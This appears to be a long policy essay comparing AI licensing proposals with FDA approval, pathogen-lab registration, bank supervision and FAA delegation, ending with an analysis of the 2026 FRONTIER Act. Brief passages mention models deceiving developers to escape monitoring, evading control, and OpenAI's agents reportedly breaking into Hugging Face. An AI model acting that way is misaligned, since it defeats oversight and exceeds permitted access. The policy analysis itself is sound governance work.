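In June 2025, then FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced a voucher program to decide some applications in one to two months. To qualify, a product had to serve one of five national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. The legal standard for approval stayed the same, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. The agency hoped to save time by reviewing parts of an application as they arrived, talking to the company more often, and having reviewers and senior officials discuss the application together.

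The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs, including enlicitide. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) says that several arrived at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. The health department, the FDA's parent, disputes the Reuters report that the program has been shelved. But the agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and its career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in the program.

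Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The controversy also extended to drug-pricing deals with the White House. Companies that had made such deals market 10 of the 22 products, according to a count by the consumer group CSPI (2026). HHS's *FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors* (2025) openly listed lower prices among the grounds for an award, so the count doesn't prove favouritism, but it does mean that a company's dealings with the president could affect how soon it got a decision on safety. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* also reports doubts about the scheme's transparency and legal basis.

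The FDA is also short of staff, with more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 after a mass departure the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It is too early to know whether the fast approvals were less safe. One of the voucher drugs, daraxonrasib for pancreatic cancer, moved no faster than breakthrough cancer drugs typically do under the older procedures, which suggests that the FDA could already move quickly when the need was obvious.

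### Could there be an FDA for AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA and co-wrote the study of its deadlines, considered the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. Applied simply to frontier AI, they argue, it would fit badly in four ways:

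- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a lab can retrain a model or connect it to new tools the week after approval.
- The harms are deeply uncertain. A trial can estimate the odds of a known kind of injury, but with AI nobody has a full list of what could go wrong.
- The risks may spread. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, whereas a criminal with a model can harm people who have never used one.
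- The work is divided. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, so it isn't obvious who should apply.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of a licence in the future. They want governments to experiment, learn from other forms of AI regulation, and improve the tests that approval would depend on.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) takes a more favorable view of the FDA as a model. This British study draws on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review, and mainly compares foundation models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes some software. It concludes that foundation models are at least as complex as those devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It therefore recommends mandatory approval before a model reaches the market, with outside audits and the burden of proof on the developer.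 In high-risk fields, products that other companies build on the model would need separate approval. The study acknowledges that the FDA tests devices in narrow contexts and might miss a general model's unexpected abilities, so it recommends new test methods and more monitoring after release.

The AI Now Institute takes no position on whether the country needs a new AI agency. It thinks the FDA's approach best suits finished applications, because an examiner can ask whether a tool for reading X-rays, for example, is safe and does its job. It sees the same obstacle as Carpenter and Ezell to applying that approach to the underlying model, and suggests looking at how financial regulators handle systemic risk. Approval limited to applications would leave a gap in a licensing law aimed at frontier models, since the gravest dangers may come from the models themselves.

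Its best argument for FDA-style approval is that drug companies learned much of what they know about their products because they needed evidence to enter the market, and AI labs might learn about their models the same way. Mark and Scher add that a regulator involved at every stage of development would be less likely to be surprised after approval. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* favours voluntary testing and shared standards, and objects that "proven safe" has no clear meaning for a model.

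The history of medicine only partly supports the advocates. The 1962 law made good trials routine, but Congress was requiring a method that already existed. British researchers had published a landmark randomised trial of an antibiotic in 1948. AI has no equivalent method for testing safety in general, only the beginnings of one for particular dangers. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) asked 100 biology experts and students to plan the steps of making a biological weapon, randomly assigning them to use the internet either alone or with the model GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference was small enough to be chance. An official could set a pass mark for a similar trial, but it would not test whether a model could cause harm without a human user. The lab would also have to repeat the trial for each new model, as drug companies do for each new drug.

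## Pathogen laboratories and banks: licensing the organisation

A regulator that approves products one at a time has to start again whenever a product changes. An entity licence avoids this because it covers the organisation, including its staff, security and risk management. The United States uses entity licences for banks and for laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. In both fields, a licensed organisation has failed badly despite years of inspections.

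### The Federal Select Agent Program

A laboratory needs a certificate from the Federal Select Agent Program to possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program, which Congress ordered after the anthrax letters of 2001. The certificate is legally a "registration", but it is in substance a licence because officials can refuse it.

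A list of pathogens and toxins determines which organisations must register. The Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025) names 63 agents, including Ebola virus, the plague bacterium, ricin and several diseases of livestock and crops. HHS and USDA must review the list every two years, and the latest review removed five agents in January 2025, according to the Federal Register (2024). A list is much easier to apply than a general definition of danger, but it still needs exceptions. Under eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the online text of the regulations, a researcher may hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. Officials can also exempt a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence.

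A laboratory applying to the Federal Select Agent Program describes its rooms and planned work, names everyone who will have access, and appoints a Responsible Official to answer for compliance. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which covers one site, specific agents and specific activities for up to three years. The laboratory also needs approval for later changes. The program approved 960 amendments in 2024, according to its annual report, and more than half changed the aims of existing work. A few experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors might need against it, require separate permission. New applicants can wait years. One of the seven that the program approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

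Individuals need clearance as well. The FBI searches its records for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction. Clearance lasts three years, and 8,902 people held it at the end of 2024. The program denied clearance to 18 people during the year, and all four who appealed lost.

More dangerous agents require tighter security. Of the 230 organisations registered at the end of 2024, 119 held "Tier 1" agents such as anthrax, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. (The total may have fallen since, because three of the five agents that came off the list were the ones laboratories most often registered with the CDC.) A Tier 1 laboratory has to assess employees before giving them access, then watch for warning signs. It needs three physical barriers, intrusion alarms, and either a security response within 15 minutes or barriers strong enough to delay intruders until help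 arrives. A site with smallpox also needs a perimeter fence, a guard force, and Top Secret clearances for staff who work with the virus unescorted. These rules are a closer precedent for securing an AI lab's model weights than drug approval is, because in both cases the main worry is that someone will steal something small and make more of it.

Inspectors, who may arrive unannounced, made 196 inspections in 2024. The program met its target of reporting findings within 30 working days for 88% of its reports in 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and nearly all the late ones followed a 43-day lapse in government funding. A laboratory that loses its registration must stop work and secure its stocks at once, even if it appeals. The maximum fine is $435,272 for an individual and $870,549 for an organisation, according to HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment*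 (2026). Actual fines have sometimes been far smaller. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive* records that a Californian institute paid $50,000 in 2007 after it synthesised a listed agent before registering. The program did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024, and relied on inspection findings and voluntary correction plans.

Laboratories reported 273 releases that year, along with nine losses and no thefts. A release can be as small as a needlestick, and none of those reported made anyone ill. Most of the losses turned out to be record-keeping errors. Unregistered organisations sent in 190 of the 273 release reports. Many clinical laboratories are unregistered because they may handle a patient's sample before they know what it contains. Of the 945 people who received medical follow-up, 876 worked at unregistered organisations. Most recorded exposures therefore happen outside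 the licensed organisations, which hold these agents on purpose. The CDC has proposed requiring anyone who discovers an unregistered agent in their possession to report it immediately, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*.

According to the program, regulated work since 2003 has caused no known deaths among laboratory workers or illness among the public. It is hard to say how much of that record is due to the licence, and luck played a large part in at least one laboratory.

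### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax spores and used gamma radiation to kill them so that other laboratories could use them safely, for example to test detectors. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). GAO later reported that Dugway had sent live anthrax 575 times since 2004, to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world. Officials found no resulting illness.

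Radiation does not always kill every spore, so Dugway needed a reliable test for survivors. A Defense Department review considered the failure to detect them the crucial mistake, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. It is an easy mistake to make when few spores survive. Suppose a treated vial still contains ten live spores, and a technician tests one-twentieth of the liquid. The chance that the sample contains none of them is:

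0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

The vial would pass six times out of ten.

This test mattered because the regulations exempt dead agents. Once Dugway had declared a batch dead, it could ship the spores without the CDC's permission, so in effect the licence holder decided which material the licence covered. The government tightened the exemption in January 2017. Under the eCFR, a laboratory now has to prove with data that its killing method works, send a signed certificate with each transfer and investigate every failure. An AI law would have the same weakness if it exempted any model that the developer had tested and found harmless.

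The CDC suspended Dugway's registration in August 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Army report*. The Army's inquiry found no single cause but severely criticised the management. Leaders had been complacent for years, overlooking rigged data and failing to act after earlier shipping mishaps, according to *Army Blames 'Complacent' Leadership at Dugway for Anthrax Scandal* (2016). Investigators recommended that the Army consider disciplining a dozen current and former employees, Federal News Network reported.

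The Defense Department also promised to adopt standard inspection criteria for its laboratories, keep a single registry of results, standardise inspectors' training, and have outside scientists review the inspections (National Geographic, 2016). These promises imply that inspectors had been using different criteria and had no single place to look up each other's findings. The scientific review may be the most important change. An inspector can check the locks and training records without asking how a laboratory confirms that its spores are dead, and only someone who understands the method can tell if it is inadequate.

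### How banks get and keep their licences

To operate as a bank, an American company needs a charter from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. Its founders present a business plan, show that they have enough money and undergo background checks. Nearly every new bank also needs deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which can refuse it. About 100 banks opened each year before 2008, but only a handful opened each year in the early 2010s. Adams and Gramlich (2016), two Federal Reserve economists, estimated that at least 75% of the decline would have happened even without any change in regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak.

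A bank must also fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors do. For larger banks, the basic requirement is 7% of assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 billion of ordinary business loans therefore needs $7 billion of capital, and can lose that much before its debts exceed its assets. Supervisors can watch this ratio, which usually falls as a bank gets into trouble, but nobody has devised a comparable measure for AI labs.

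Examiners visit smaller banks every 12 to 18 months and work at the largest ones year-round. They go through loan files and risk models, then send the bank a list of problems to fix. They also grade it from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. A bad grade raises the bank's insurance premium and can prevent it from buying other companies.

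These ratings are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own. Secrecy encourages bankers to be frank and stops a bad rating from causing a run. But it also protects weak managers from investor pressure and keeps the public from judging the supervisors. An AI regulator would face a similar choice about whether to publish its findings, since a public report on a lab's poor security would help thieves.

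Large banks have to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could fail without a bailout. In 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the plans of five of the eight most important American banks. They also found Wells Fargo's second attempt inadequate, and restricted the bank's expansion until it produced a better plan. Regulators could similarly require an AI lab to plan for bankruptcy and say who would guard its model weights.

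### What the examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds at low fixed rates. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80% of its face value once new bonds pay 4%. By the end of 2022 the bank had about $15 billion of losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, almost as much as its shareholders' stake. The rules let it leave those losses out of its capital ratio, which stayed well above the minimum.

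The examiners had noticed much of this. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). He reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021 examiners had listed six weaknesses in its preparations for a rush of withdrawals. In 2022 they marked down its management, began drafting an enforcement agreement that summer, and in November criticised how it modelled interest-rate risk. They were still drafting the agreement when the bank collapsed.

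On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

Barr concluded that supervisors had failed to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough. They had wanted more evidence and consensus before acting, and the Federal Reserve had relaxed its approach to banks of this size a few years earlier. Michelle Bowman, who took over Barr's supervisory post in 2025, has argued instead that examiners paid too much attention to procedures and too little to financial risks. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit examiners' formal warnings largely to problems that could materially damage a bank's finances. Bowman may be right that long lists of minor findings bury the serious ones, but the examiners had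 raised the right subjects, liquidity and interest rates, and the bank could still delay acting on them.

Enforcement is difficult partly because a warning letter is mild and closing a bank is drastic. The Federal Reserve chose a penalty between the two for Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2018 it barred the bank from growing until the bank had repaired its management, and it did not lift the cap until 2025. A regulator could similarly bar an AI lab from training larger models until the lab had fixed, say, its security. Such a ban would work best if it took effect automatically after a missed deadline, so that officials did not have to agree on it first.

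### Lending moves outside the banks

Strict rules for one kind of organisation can push business towards another. Nonbank mortgage companies made 39% of American home loans in 2008 and about two-thirds by 2022, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2024), a panel of federal regulators. These companies take no deposits, so they need no bank charter and do not have to meet banks' capital requirements. Businesses have similarly turned to private credit funds. The IMF (2024) put their worldwide size at $2.1 trillion in 2023, with about three-quarters in the United States.

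Regulation explains only part of the shift. Using an economic model, Buchak and colleagues (2018) attributed about 60% of the growth in non-bank mortgage lending between 2007 and 2015 to regulation and 30% to better technology. The shift also has benefits, because a fund whose investors cannot withdraw their money at short notice is less prone to runs than a bank. But banks have lent more than $1 trillion to other financial companies, so some of the risk that left banks could return to them.

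### The Carnegie proposal for AI developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to the developer, much as banking rules apply to the bank. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, they argue, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking, because a widely used model needs constant protection against new attacks.

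Much of their argument concerns the weakness of compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when it had more computing time for each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although OpenAI had almost certainly trained it with less than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also getting harder to define. States could disagree on whether a lab must count the operations that produced its artificial training data, or those used in a failed run. They could also disagree on whether the law covers a low-compute model built on a more efficient design that a covered model produced. Labs would prefer whichever answers kept them below the threshold.

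CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* defends training compute as a trigger partly because it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint is compatible with this defense, because o1 was a new type of model. A compute threshold works while labs keep improving their models in the same way, but Congress can't assume they will.

A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous capabilities, but then a lab could stay outside it by not looking for those capabilities. Some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a lab's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Rules for the company can cover all these risks, and they avoid disputes over how much a lab must change a model before it counts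 as new. The lab could report regularly on any major new capabilities in the models it is training, storing or using.

As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a trigger that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the spending threshold with a compute threshold. State laws already use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Start-ups would fall well below $1 billion, and the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do.

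Companies might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. That seems right for the largest labs. But spending is an imperfect proxy, since an efficient lab could match the models of a rival that spends more and stay below the threshold.

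Cheaper models are a harder problem. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a company might build such a model for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They fear that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty, and they favour heavy spending on defences instead. They add that the leading labs would still need their own rules, because the newest risks would appear there first. The growth of non-bank lending makes the concern more serious, although frontier training is harder to move than mortgage lending because so few companies can afford it.

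Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say whether developers should need a licence. Their framework could include anything from disclosure duties to supervision as intensive as a nuclear plant's. Another option is a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI, and argues that all frontier developers should have to follow its rules. Members could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body.

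The Select Agent Program covers small organisations better than a spending threshold would. A university with one freezer of plague bacteria needs a certificate, however small its budget, because the requirement depends on what it holds. An AI law could work the same way if officials could list dangerous models as precisely as they list pathogens. For now, they would have to test each model to find out whether it belonged on the list.

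## Aircraft and the FRONTIER Act: delegating the checks

Testing every frontier model would take more experts than a government office is likely to employ. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the same problem with aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would also rely on private checkers, but they would work for outside firms that the government licenses. The AI labs would not need a licence. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after the FAA delegated checks to Boeing's employees. Whether the bill's system would work better depends mainly on who chooses the checkers, who pays them and what the company has to tell them.

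### Three certificates for an airliner

The FAA's system goes back to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a list of the rules that apply, called the certification basis, a term that *Certified Safe* borrowed for its AI scheme. They then agree on how the company will prove it meets each rule, whether by calculation, ground test or test flight. A production certificate approves the manufacturer's quality controls, which must ensure that every aircraft matches the design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Software copies perfectly, so an AI law would have little use for certifying each copy. The production certificate is more relevant, because it depends on how the company works, much as a bank's charter does.

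The protection an aircraft system needs depends on what happens if it fails. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure, which reduces safety margins and adds to the crew's workload, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. A sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours is therefore reliable enough for the first category but fails 10,000 times too often for the second. This means that the person who classifies a failure largely decides how many backups the aircraft will carry.

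### The employees who act for the FAA

Congress has allowed aviation regulators to delegate this work since 1950. GAO found that by 2004 delegates were carrying out more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, who reported their findings directly to the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company selects and manages the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing received this authorization in 2009. Its unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 45.

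There is a good case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any visiting official could. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American flying also became very safe under this system. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person.

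### What Boeing held back about the 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. When Boeing fitted larger engines to create the 737 MAX, it applied to amend the old certificate, which exempted the new plane from some newer rules. The engines tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. At first MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could activate repeatedly and relied on a single sensor.

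Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise it and react within seconds. That classification allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency.

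Boeing also kept MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, with the FAA's consent. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about how widely the system now operated. (A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.) Those officials set training requirements, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training.

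Meanwhile, the FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing, from 28 of the project's 87 certification plans at the start to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general (2020).

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia repeatedly triggered MCAS until the pilots lost control, and 189 people died. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other regulators had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

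Delegation explains only part of this. The technical pilots were not FAA delegates, and they would have had the same reason to mislead a government inspector. FAA managers had also approved the delegation one plan at a time. But the arrangement put employees who held damaging information under managers who wanted the aircraft delivered. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the company's delegates said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The arrangement also left the FAA too poorly informed to know what to ask. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of ten aviation authorities, concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

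### The reforms of 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each employee whom a manufacturer picks as a delegate, and it bars the manufacturer from interfering with that person's work. Before delegating findings about a new critical system, the agency must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information without being asked, and their employees gained whistleblower protection.

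The results so far are mixed. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganised unit offered fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not reinstalled four bolts, though nobody died. The fault was in production, which the reforms had addressed less directly than design, and the FAA responded by capping Boeing's output of 737s at 38 a month.

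In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. They included pressing a delegate to sign off an aircraft that the delegate had found did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Managers were still pressuring delegates about three years after the reform, but this delegate objected and the FAA found out, which is more than happened in 2012. In the same month that it proposed the fine, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates itself, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors.

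### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, brought the idea of licensing AI labs' auditors to Congress in early June 2026 with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required every large AI lab, defined as one with more than $500 million in revenue, to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed to judge whether the lab was controlling its catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defended the use of private bodies as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

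The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted that such preemption had been controversial over the past year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier-model part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

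The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts labs into tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it:

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor each year; register |
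| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO |

The spending tests resemble the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but the bill adds them to the compute threshold instead of offering them as an alternative. A lab that spent $20 billion and kept every model below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the bill. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation, which would protect small firms as computing gets cheaper, but could not lower them to cover models that become dangerous with less computing.

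### What the labs would owe

A large lab's safety framework would cover much the same subjects as those the state laws require. But the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment, whereas the states largely let a lab set its own standard. The lab would have to publish its framework within a year. It would also send a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models every three months, unless it agreed on another schedule with the Under Secretary.

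A lab would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. The term covers theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If lives were in immediate danger, the lab would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, hoped to add rules on containment after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also hoped to have a committee take up the bill in September. The July text requires labs to report loss of control but doesn't define it, and has no specific rule on containing a model during tests.

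The registration clause looks most like a licence. A large lab "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no ground for rejecting an applicant as unsafe. The penalty for ignoring the rule is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that spends billions on AI. Most other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. A year at that maximum would take about a fifth of the average annual revenue of the smallest lab in the top tier.

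### How an IVO would get its licence

An organization applying to be an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would keep up with new models. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular risks. The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on certain findings, including that the IVO had lost its independence or that its methods had become obsolete.

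Once hired, the IVO could ask for unredacted records and for access to the lab's staff and systems. It would report to the lab and the Under Secretary at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments at any time. In a separate yearly compliance audit, an auditor who needs no licence checks whether the lab has followed its own framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the lab's safeguards are good enough.

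"Good enough" has an unusual definition. The lab's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model promised $200 billion in benefits and carried a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss would be:

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

The model would pass even if the lab could halve the risk for a few million dollars. A more dangerous model could also pass if it were more useful. A nuclear regulator's benchmark for core damage, by contrast, does not loosen when electricity becomes more valuable. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the bill lets companies weigh these costs and benefits and make the initial decision to release, even though they have a strong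 incentive to go ahead.

The IVO would check the lab's judgement but could not overrule it. A lab that received a report that its safeguards were inadequate would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would then give its opinion of the response, and the Under Secretary would receive a copy. A lab that failed to respond would break the law, but one that responded that it intended to do nothing would not clearly break it. One clause requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but the only licences in the bill belong to IVOs, so the clause may well apply only to them.

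### Does the lab control its checkers?

The June draft and the July bill both improve on Boeing's arrangement in one respect, because an IVO's staff would work for another company and the lab could not cut their pay or put them first in line for layoffs. However, the lab would choose its IVO and presumably pay it. The July bill bars a lab from tying the compliance auditor's fee to the result, but sets no such rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest and funding disclosures to regulations.

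Even with a fixed fee, an IVO would be under pressure to please a lab that could replace it the next year. If six labs qualified for the top tier and three IVOs shared them equally, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its business. It would therefore have a reason to avoid reports that a client would dislike, even if nobody threatened it.

The bill does give IVOs a strong reason to report weaknesses, perhaps too strong. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. An IVO worried about its licence might list every weakness it could think of, and Michelle Bowman says bank examiners came to obscure serious problems in this way. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe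 unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. But without some such protection, few firms would risk auditing a product that could do billions of dollars of damage.

The 737 MAX also shows what can happen when a checker doesn't know what to ask for. The July bill gives the IVO access "upon request", so a lab may not have to volunteer an alarming internal test. The 2020 aviation law puts the duty to disclose on the manufacturer. The bill would require labs to publish a new report when they substantially modify a model, which might catch a change like the strengthening of MCAS. But that duty applies at release, and the lab would be the first to judge whether a change was substantial.

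Employees are the most likely source of such information, but the July bill protects them less than the June draft did. The draft offered whistleblowers reinstatement and double back pay, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill dropped these protections while creating a confidential channel for anyone to report an incident. A lab employee could lose their job for using it.

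The supervisor might be as thinly staffed as the FAA's Boeing office. The June draft gave the work to CAISI, the federal testing office, and authorised $100 million a year for it, nearly seven times its current $15 million. It also let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal government scale. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July bill drops CAISI, the money and the hiring powers, and creates the Under Secretary's post in little more than a definition. The bill allows fees from large labs, but only to cover the cost of registration. Without more money and expertise, the office could end up licensing IVOs without being able to tell good ones from bad ones.

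### Emergency orders

The July bill contains one power to stop a lab. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that the Secretary found to present an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that reached the same conclusion would have to refer the matter within 72 hours. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through certain routes such as a biological weapon or a model that evades control.

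The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without notice if there was too little time to give it. The order would last up to 45 days, and the lab could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

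This resembles the NRC's power to shut down a reactor immediately and argue the case afterwards, but the NRC's order applies to a company that already needed permission to operate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would be free to act until the government made its case. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent a repeat of the June 2026 export licence if officials justified it on those grounds, but they might get around the rule by citing another reason, such as espionage.

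A wide gap separates an IVO's unfavorable report from an emergency order. A lab could have poor security and weak tests for years without anyone being able to show that catastrophe was imminent. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors faced a similar gap. They had a long list of findings but few measures short of closure that they were willing to use.

### The bargain over state law

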